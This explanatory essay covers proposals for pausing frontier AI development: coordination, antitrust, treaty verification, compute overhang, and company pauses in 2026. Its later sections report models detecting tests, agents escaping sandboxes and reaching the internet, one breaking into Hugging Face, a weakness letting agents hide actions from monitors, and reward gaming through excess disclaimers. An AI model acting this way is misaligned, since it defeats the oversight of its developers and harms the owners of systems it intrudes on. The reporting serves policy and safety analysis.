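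John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. It is useful in a stag hunt because each hunter needs to know that the others also want the stag. Schulman hoped companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

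Signing does not commit anyone to stopping. Most of the 1,386 signatories cannot decide what their employers do, and the executives who can did not promise to hold back a model if their rivals did the same. Sutskever added that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that AI developers should all pause work when one developer's model fails a safety test. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and tell the other developers. They would all stop work on similar models, restrict access to any they had already released, and hold off publishing related research.

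During the pause, the developer would contain the model, find out why it had failed and add safeguards. Work would resume once the model passed a further set of tests, which Alaga and Schuett think should perhaps be harder than the ones it failed. They leave others to define how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, and call defining this one of the most difficult parts of the scheme.

Alaga and Schuett compare several ways of making developers comply. Under a purely voluntary version, only public pressure and whistleblowers would hold companies to their commitments. Developers could instead sign a contract with financial penalties, although a company that expected a large profit might pay the penalty and continue. Alaga and Schuett see most promise in having one outside auditor test every participant's models, tell the other participants when a model fails, and decide when work can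 resume. Eventually they want a law that requires both the tests and the pauses.

An auditor whom every company trusts could get them to stop racing each other, because each would learn that the others had stopped without having to take their word for it. A company that joins the scheme also gives up nothing until a test finds danger, so even a sceptical one might join. But as Alaga and Schuett admit, a single capable developer that stayed out could cause severe harm.

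Companies could also abuse the scheme. A developer in the lead might raise a false alarm to delay its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett would guard against this with transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. They reason that a false alarm would need the help of several teams and that someone would reveal it. They also worry that developers would train models to pass the tests.

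OpenAI's Astra has since exposed another gap, because its testers reached no verdict. Under a rule that stops work only after a failure, every developer could have continued. A rule that stops work whenever testers are unsure would apply to such a model, but it might stop the whole industry most of the time, because recent models can often tell that they are being tested.

### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to stop together may break antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust specialists, write that American courts might refuse to consider a scheme's public benefit once they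 had found it anticompetitive.

Companies could lower the legal risk by each promising to pause without discussing it with the others. An auditor could also pass on news of failed tests so that competitors never spoke directly. But the promises that are safest in law reassure rivals the least. A company that is not allowed to ask its competitor whether it will stop has to guess, and in a stag hunt that uncertainty can lead both to continue even if each would prefer that they both stop.

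Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss joint limits on pace, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed variations of his proposal within hours. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, but he was talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety. A company can do that alone, for instance by letting in outside evaluators. He did not say that competitors could agree to limit their pace.

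Eight days after Amodei's essay appeared, The Next Web reported that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the consumers' lawyers built the complaint from the companies' public statements. The lawyers date the alleged agreement to the July statement, which asked the government for help with coordination, and use that statement as evidence of collusion. They argue that slower progress makes paid subscriptions worth less.

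The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement. It isn't obvious that three chief executives made a deal by publicly praising an essay, and Amodei's request for a waiver implies that he thought a deal would need one. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to forbid the conversations that coordination requires.

Existing antitrust exemptions give only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research, but Holland & Knight concludes that companies may need new legislation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as limited to safety measures. A narrow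 exemption, such as one for sharing test results, would pose far less risk to competition than one that let companies agree when to release their next models.

### Whether the leading companies would gain

Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies also suspect that the request for an exemption is "moat-digging", an attempt to build barriers that keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The charge is easy to understand. Training the next model is expensive, and a company must keep doing it because its rivals do. If they all agreed to wait, each could keep selling its current model while spending less, and no newcomer could overtake them.

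How a pause would affect each company depends largely on what it stops. If every company had to halt training, each would keep its present rank, which suits the leader. If the rule instead capped models at the level of today's best, a company six months behind could catch up in about six months, and the leader would lose its advantage. But the cap would also protect the leading companies from any newcomer with a better idea.

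Amodei has supported some measures that a company seeking protection from competitors would be expected to oppose. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect AI companies from being sued for harm they cause. This is some evidence that he wants more than protection from competitors, but it is not conclusive, because large companies can afford regulation more easily than small ones.

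The danger may also be real whatever the companies' motives are. The consumers suing them accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but object to letting profit-making companies arrange it in private, which they say "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Their criticism is strong against a pact whose members write the limits and judge their own compliance, but much weaker against limits set by law and checked by outsiders.

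### A national law

A law avoids much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with one another. It also removes the need for trust, since a company knows that its domestic rivals face the same penalties. Carlsmith thinks that if a mistake could kill everyone, it is natural to demand that a company prove to a neutral party that its model is safe. Governments already demand detailed proof of safety for nuclear power stations and airliners.

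The AI Futures Project drew up several possible laws in August 2026. The simplest would impose a pause by requiring companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Companies could keep earning money but could not train new frontier models. The project regards this as a stopgap because companies might prepare training data in advance, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

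A longer-lasting rule might reserve 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. To stop companies from labeling capabilities work as safety research, the project would make them publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that cheated would then be funding research that all its competitors could use. However, safety researchers might avoid studying the newest models for fear of revealing how they work, so the project would begin with a safety share of about 5% and adjust the rules before raising it.

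Another option would let companies use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's voluntary delay is 14 days, about a twentieth as long. The rule would barely slow progress if AI systems helped little with research, so people who doubt that AI will help much might accept it.

The project's preferred law would require each company to keep the chance that its work leads to an irreversible AI takeover below, say, 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk independently, the combined chance of a takeover would reach 40% in about 17 months. The project chose such a high limit because it doubts that the United States could get the risk much lower on its own while staying ahead of China.

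Estimates of this kind depend heavily on judgment, so companies would press the assessors for favourable answers, and a government could use the law against a company it disliked. Rules that set shares of compute are harder to abuse because they apply to every company equally. The project would therefore start with these simpler rules, although they do not reward a company for building a safer model.

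The main objection to any national law is that China would carry on. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies get much of their progress from American algorithms and from training on the output of American models. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by other states. If they race ahead, China may steal the result, so slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the American lead.

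Both estimates are the project's own, and it expects a national pause to gain a year at most. A country that pauses alone uses up its lead, as a company does. The United States would have to speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The project accepts this, but argues that China might copy the law, and that an American government with some practice at pacing AI development could negotiate a better treaty.

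In 2023, Alaga and Schuett also thought fears about China were overblown. They expected American pauses to be short and export controls to keep advanced chips out of China. They also thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier models because those companies feared trouble with the Communist Party. In 2026, Chinese companies were only four to eight months behind American ones, which suggests that Alaga and Schuett underestimated them.

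The project's members believe the American government could require pacing immediately, although some measures may need Congress to act. They disagree about whether aggressive limits would be worthwhile today, but they all favour a trial, such as reserving 5% to 20% of compute for safety research, so that officials learn how to run such a system before they depend on it.

### The United States and China

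After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side. They are almost the same, except that the American one calls AI "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

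Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

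None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, and Trump has ruled out such limits. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anyone stifle the technology. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for international cooperation. But Xi has mostly asked for open-source AI and help for developing countries, which would spread the technology and might not slow it. He also told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

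Chinese state media rejected Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Global Times accused him of trying to exclude China from governing AI, and China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Amodei did include authoritarian governments in the last step of his plan, but he also wrote that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, and he supports bills to tighten controls on chips.

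Controls on chips give the United States a longer lead, so it could pause for longer on its own, but they also give China grounds to think that talk of safety is a cover for rivalry, which makes mutual restraint less likely. The longer lead is worth more to a country that expects China to race whatever happens. If a joint pause is possible, the controls could sacrifice years of extra time, since the AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement might gain years or even decades, against about one year for the United States alone. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries were still in dispute over AI chips and export controls when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and that the leaders were expected to meet again at the December G20 summit in Miami.

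Carlsmith doesn't think an agreement has to be wholly voluntary. A coalition could offer other countries benefits for joining and restrict trade with those that refused. Some researchers hope the threat of sabotage would restrain reckless projects, but he considers this dangerously unstable, partly because it would break down once a country learned to defend itself. The more force a coalition used, the greater the danger of war between major powers.

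The channel for reporting incidents is a more modest start. The two governments could use it to warn each other that a model had proved dangerous, much as Alaga and Schuett's auditor would warn companies. Neither government has yet promised to stop anything when it receives such a warning.

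## Checking a pause and what happens when it ends

If the American and Chinese governments went beyond reporting incidents and agreed to stop training larger models, each would want its own evidence that the other had stopped. How much it could get depends on what the pause forbids. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but it is easy to hide ten researchers who have found a better way to train models. Their discovery could let somebody build the forbidden model with far fewer chips.

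### What an inspector could see

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few factories can produce them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in 2025, would put monitors in the chip factories. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave and track them to a data centre.

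For chips already in use, inspectors would have to work from old sales records, which would miss some of the chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China. China is also building its own chip supply chain.

Electricity use reveals the largest data centres. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and waste heat of such a site. Aluminium smelters use a comparable amount of power, so inspectors might have to visit them to check for hidden chips. But satellites would not find 16 H100s, which draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

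Inspectors inside a data centre need to know what the chips are doing. The developer could give them its training code, data, logs and saved copies of the model, and they could rerun a sample of the logged work to see whether they get the same result. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so a data centre with slow connections can serve customers but can't train a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of verification methods, rates limiting connections as relatively promising. It may work less well against reinforcement learning, because having a model produce attempts at a task looks a lot like serving customers.

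### One verification regime, step by step

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would start with the United States and China, which would form its Executive Council, and then bring in other countries. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is a low limit, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many. Developers could keep running their existing models, but each further training run on one of them could use at most 10²³ operations.

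A new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Before approving it, they would see the code and data and check that every technique was on an approved list. Smaller runs would not need approval.

Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to declare it and keep it in a building open to inspectors. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. The table shows why the search would begin with the largest clusters. The times in the table assume that chips run at half their top speed, using low-precision arithmetic.

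| H100s in cluster | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time for a run 100 times as large | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. The plan to register the smallest clusters in the second year conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to register everything.

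Countries would halt chip production wherever they couldn't monitor it. In declared data centres, they would combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of logged work. If they still couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

To find undeclared sites, each government would rely heavily on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom treaty members would offer asylum. A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours of approval. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was at the site.

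Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or air strikes on data centres. A country could withdraw after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions, so the withdrawal rule would depend on how far the remaining members were willing to go to enforce it.

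### Which parts exist

Much of the work of checking a pause is ordinary arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years of the START I treaty on nuclear missiles. Satellites and sales records are also already available.

The parts specific to AI are largely untested. Nobody has shown that inspectors could work out what 100,000 chips are computing if the government that owns them is trying to deceive the inspectors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the same institute, lists how to monitor known chips during a halt as an open research question.

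Better chips could eventually do some of the inspectors' work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that would sign a cryptographic certificate for each job, recording how they produced a model or test result. Other chips might block forbidden jobs, but making them resist tampering by their owners is a major technical challenge. Scher and colleagues expect secure mechanisms of this kind to take two to five years to develop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some verification research takes a long time and can't be sped up by doing the work in parallel, so it has to begin early.

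One of the treaty's assumptions may be out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to advance AI research substantially, so inspectors could focus on the training of new models. A year later, Amodei attributed much faster progress to AI systems that help build their successors. If he is right, a pause would also have to restrict what existing models do, and Scher and colleagues consider that much harder to check.

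### Why algorithms are harder to watch than chips

A better training algorithm fits in a small file and needs no factory or power line. Researchers need chips to test it, and Carlsmith thinks this would help governments restrict such work, but a test can use far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

Better algorithms also weaken limits on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To maintain the same protection, governments would have to lower the size of the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored at that rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. The rules would then begin to cover ordinary computers in offices and homes. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models,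 cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to around two years of ordinary progress.

The treaty therefore bans research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would check this mainly by monitoring people. They would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, but a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

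Carlsmith thinks a government that bans such research at home could enforce the ban fairly well, as governments already do with chemical weapons research. He is much less confident that one government could check another. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme for years despite an international ban, because the ban had no effective means of verification. He writes that surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret AI research worldwide would be "extremely scary in itself", partly because it could make authoritarian rule easier.

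### How quickly a hidden project could catch up

Carlsmith estimates how long a secret project would need to draw level with developers that had stopped. He uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If h is the halving time and s is the project's compute as a share of the leader's, the project catches up after

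T = h × log₂(1/s)

A project with a tenth of the compute needs about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months, and one with a hundredth needs 6.6, or 53 months.

The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the rate at about sixfold a year, or a halving every 4.6 months. The table compares these rates.

| Fall in compute needed | Catch-up time with 10% of the compute | Catch-up time with 1% of the compute |
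|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
| Halves every 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Halves every 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| Sixfold a year | 15 months | 31 months |

Epoch AI's estimate is also very uncertain. A project with a tenth of the compute would need 25 months if the true rate were threefold a year, and 11 months if it were twelvefold.

A pause might slow this progress considerably. The estimates come from years when a whole industry was improving algorithms and had plenty of chips for experiments. Carlsmith expects slower progress if fewer people work on capabilities with less compute. In the AI Futures Project's model, a company with a tenth of the research compute advances at about a sixth of the speed. If the hidden project had to make all its progress alone at that rate, 27 months would become 13 years. That figure is probably too optimistic,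 because the project could also use published research, stolen methods and AI systems that do research.

The hidden project's size affects how easy it is to detect as well as how fast it can move. If the leader has the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s, a hidden project with a tenth of that would need tens of thousands of chips, which intelligence services could probably find. A project with a hundredth would need only a few thousand, which would be much easier to miss.

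Matching the paused frontier may not be dangerous in itself, since other developers already had models that capable when they stopped. If the first dangerous model needs four times as much compute as the best existing one, the project has to wait for the compute requirement to halve twice more, which takes another 16 months at the eight-month rate. The project has no such margin to cross if the pause begins after somebody has built a dangerous model.

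### Letting safety research continue

The treaty's compute limits would allow many small safety experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents trained each small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. If that chip worked as fast as the treaty's calculations assume, all 1,601 runs together took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, less than a third of what the treaty would allow for a single run without approval.

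The harder problem is that the treaty's restrictions on new training methods also apply to methods for training honest models. The treaty forbids improvements to training that would significantly increase general capabilities. For runs above 10²² operations, it allows only approved techniques, so researchers would have to wait for officials to approve a new alignment method before testing it at that scale. The officials might find that the method also made models more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Interpretability research could raise a similar problem if researchers studying how a model solves a problem learned how to build a more efficient one.

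Officials could classify such research as "controlled" instead of prohibiting it. Researchers could then continue but would have to let an international office, with a representative from every member country, review their work. Review would make it harder to disguise capabilities research as safety research, but it could also spread any capability advance to rival governments. The AI Futures Project's proposal to make American companies publish their safety research has the same drawback.

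Research by AI systems would be even harder to police. If 1,000 copies of a model were writing training code, an inspector would have to read and understand the code to know whether it was for testing honesty or improving capabilities. Forbidding automated research would make the pause easier to check, but it would remove what Carlsmith considers the main source of safety progress. That loss would matter less to Scher and colleagues, who doubt that automated alignment research will work. They argue that early systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly and that people may be unable to trust those systems.

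### Approving the next model

Within one country, a company could submit its safety evidence, including trade secrets, to officials who don't build models. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rival governments. If an American company gave its methods to an international panel, the American government would assume the methods would soon reach China. Any secret project that obtained them would also catch up sooner, so approving one model could shorten the time available to make the next one safe.

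Scher and colleagues' treaty would require its technical body to share everything it learned with both the American and Chinese governments. That may be tolerable while larger training runs can use only approved techniques, but it would be much harder to accept when a company wanted to resume development with a method its rivals didn't have.

They don't specify exact conditions for ending the pause. Their suggestions include a years-long record of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to build the next systems. A shared project would reduce the need for secrecy between rivals, but Carlsmith worries that it would concentrate too much power. Countries could instead keep separate projects and share their methods freely, but the leading country would then give up its algorithmic lead.

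Certificates signed by chips might reveal less, because a company could prove that a particular model achieved a particular result in an agreed test without handing over the model. But the certificate would be only as useful as the test, and models such as OpenAI's Astra can often detect when they are being tested.

### Overhang

During a pause that stops only large training runs, factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms on small models. Companies also collect data and plan experiments they can't yet run at full size. When the pause ends, they can use all of this at once in large training runs.

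Suppose a company's fleet of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, and the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. After a one-year pause, the company could train a model with the equivalent of about 11 times as much compute as before, and after a two-year pause, 128 times as much. The growth would have been the same without a pause, so the company's first new model could be about as capable as if development had never stopped. The safety team would have had extra time, but it wouldn't have studied the models that would otherwise have been built in between.

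The real jump would probably be smaller. Companies may buy fewer chips when they can't train larger models, and algorithms that work in small experiments can fail at full size. Developers would also lack the intermediate models that could have helped them with research.

Belrose considers sudden jumps especially dangerous because they leave developers little time to notice and correct bad behaviour. She argues that better hardware alone could cause such a jump after a long pause. She estimated in 2023 that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, so it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.

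Governments could raise the limit gradually. If they let developers triple the size of training runs every three months, with safety tests in between, using up a 128-fold overhang would take five steps and at least a year. Belrose doubts this would fully solve the problem, because the compute available for legal training would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. She also expects politics to make the end of a pause rushed or haphazard.

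Limits on chip production would reduce the overhang more directly. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let the Executive Council cap production so that factories could replace old chips without building up a large reserve. Such a cap is more effective because AI chips typically last only a few years. Destroying existing chips and factories would go further and might force a country that broke the treaty to spend a decade or more rebuilding. Scher and colleagues rejected that option because it would also end the safe use of existing models.

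The pauses that are easiest to check leave the largest overhang. Inspectors could check a ban on large training runs mainly by watching big data centres, but chips would still accumulate and algorithms would still improve. Stopping chip production and algorithm research as well would leave little overhang, but governments would also have to monitor research, and chipmakers would lose much of their business.

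### Partial pauses

Holden Karnofsky, who helped promote companies' conditional-pause policies and is married to Anthropic's president, said in 2023 that he would choose a global pause if everyone shared his views on the danger of AI. The pause would cover more capable general models, the chips most useful for training them and important algorithmic advances. But he worried that campaigning for it might lead to a much weaker pause.

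A government might ban large training runs but allow better algorithms, further training of existing models and more chip production. Developers could then find a new way to scale that the ban didn't cover, or officials could accept safeguards that looked convincing but weren't sufficient. The public might also decide that campaigners had "cried wolf". Karnofsky feared that progress would then be much faster, and the international race more intense, than without the pause.

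He also worried about rules so loose that they depended on companies' honesty. Under such rules, the developers most concerned about safety might stop, leaving the work to those who cared less.

Even so, Karnofsky thought some partial pauses would be worthwhile. He would probably have welcomed an American law against training runs larger than those of the day, even with weak enforcement and no limits on chips or algorithms. His support depended on the law having broad public backing and being meant to last until scientists could put a convincing limit on the risks. He hoped the law would show other countries that the danger was serious and lead to better enforcement. He thought a pause by executive order would be harmful if the next administration was likely to cancel it and enforcement was patchy. He held both views with little confidence, but the expected length of a pause does matter,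 because companies that expect it to end soon can stockpile chips for that day.

### How long a pause could hold

Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States and China alone to last a couple of years before another country catches up. Carlsmith thinks that if a large coalition joined and monitored chips, its members could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody would build AI capable of ending the world. He doubts a pause could last for decades, because governments can leave an agreement and nobody can reliably rule out secret research. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last as long as necessary, possibly for decades, but they accept that world leaders might eventually have to choose between the danger of a secret project and the danger of ending the pause themselves.

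The catch-up calculation also points to a few years. A hidden project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about two and a half years to catch up at Epoch AI's rate and four and a half at the rate Carlsmith uses. It would need longer if the pause slowed algorithmic progress. It therefore seems plausible that a well-inspected international pause could last roughly two to five years, provided it begins before anyone has a dangerous model. It would probably be shorter if a government hid many chips before inspections began, or if existing models could do most of the research needed to improve themselves. Two to five years would cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but not the 25-year strands of research that Soares imagined.

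## What companies did when they paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their own work in 2026. The pauses lasted from 11 days to at least six weeks, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. No group of countries has yet tried a pause with inspections.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
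| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | Testing and repair of those environments | About a month | Each repaired environment passes a new review |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Other research and customer products | Two weeks | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
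| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Other reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some | A working real-time monitor, plus human review for some |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days | Flaws fixed, monitoring and shutdown improved |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress |

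Most of these details come from the companies themselves, mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### OpenAI's August pause

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

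On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Much of the work on Astra then had to wait until engineers moved it to more isolated systems. They moved safety and alignment work first, so alignment researchers could probably use Astra while some other projects waited. OpenAI did not say how long this advantage lasted.

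The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. On 18 August OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before going ahead. It restarted the run ten days later, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company did not say in either post how much evidence of alignment would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have kept the run on hold.

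That run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not by itself delay the version OpenAI was about to sell. OpenAI released that version on 3 September, six days after the restart, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI says it delayed other parts of Astra's development and release, but it gave no original date, so the delay can't be measured.

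OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". In mid-August, around the time of the pause, its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting them, according to Fortune (2026). The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. Some experiments may have been safety work, and researchers may have run more small experiments because they could not run large ones. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a general slowdown in research.

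### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and some of them reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed on 1 October. It announced this three weeks later.

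The September incident also tested the safeguards from August. OpenAI had told its teams to stop a suspicious run if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitor flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours.

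Of all the pauses, this one has the clearest link between the time gained and how OpenAI used it. If training had continued during the search for flaws, a model in training might have exploited one before engineers fixed it. Researchers relied on AI agents for the search and gave them code and hints. This is a small example of the late pause that Kwa and Carlsmith favour, in which AI systems do safety work while capabilities work is paused.

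How well the repairs worked is less certain. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

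### Anthropic's spring freeze and summer pause

Problems in training led to Anthropic's first pauses of the year. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Engineers restored a copy saved before the model learned these habits and changed the training environments.

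By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (sets of tasks with the tools and scoring used to train a model on them) faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which could teach the model to hide that reasoning.

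In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that manages them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, such as tasks a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

The freeze is good evidence for the value of time, because Anthropic was short of people to judge flagged environments. Four times as many chips would have let it flag more environments but wouldn't have added people to review them. Pausing new environments gave the existing staff a chance to catch up, though it didn't make their judgment reliable. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

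Anthropic's security team began a separate effort in early April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these transfers together with the summer pause, which came months later.

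The summer pause came after Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company stopped outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk environments. Engineers used the time to build a monitor that detects attempts to escape or to probe a system aggressively.

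By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review before they could restart, and others needed an improved version of the monitor. Anthropic tied each restart to a particular repair instead of a fixed date, which made this closer to a conditional pause, although Anthropic alone judged whether the repairs were good enough.

### Anthropic's November delay

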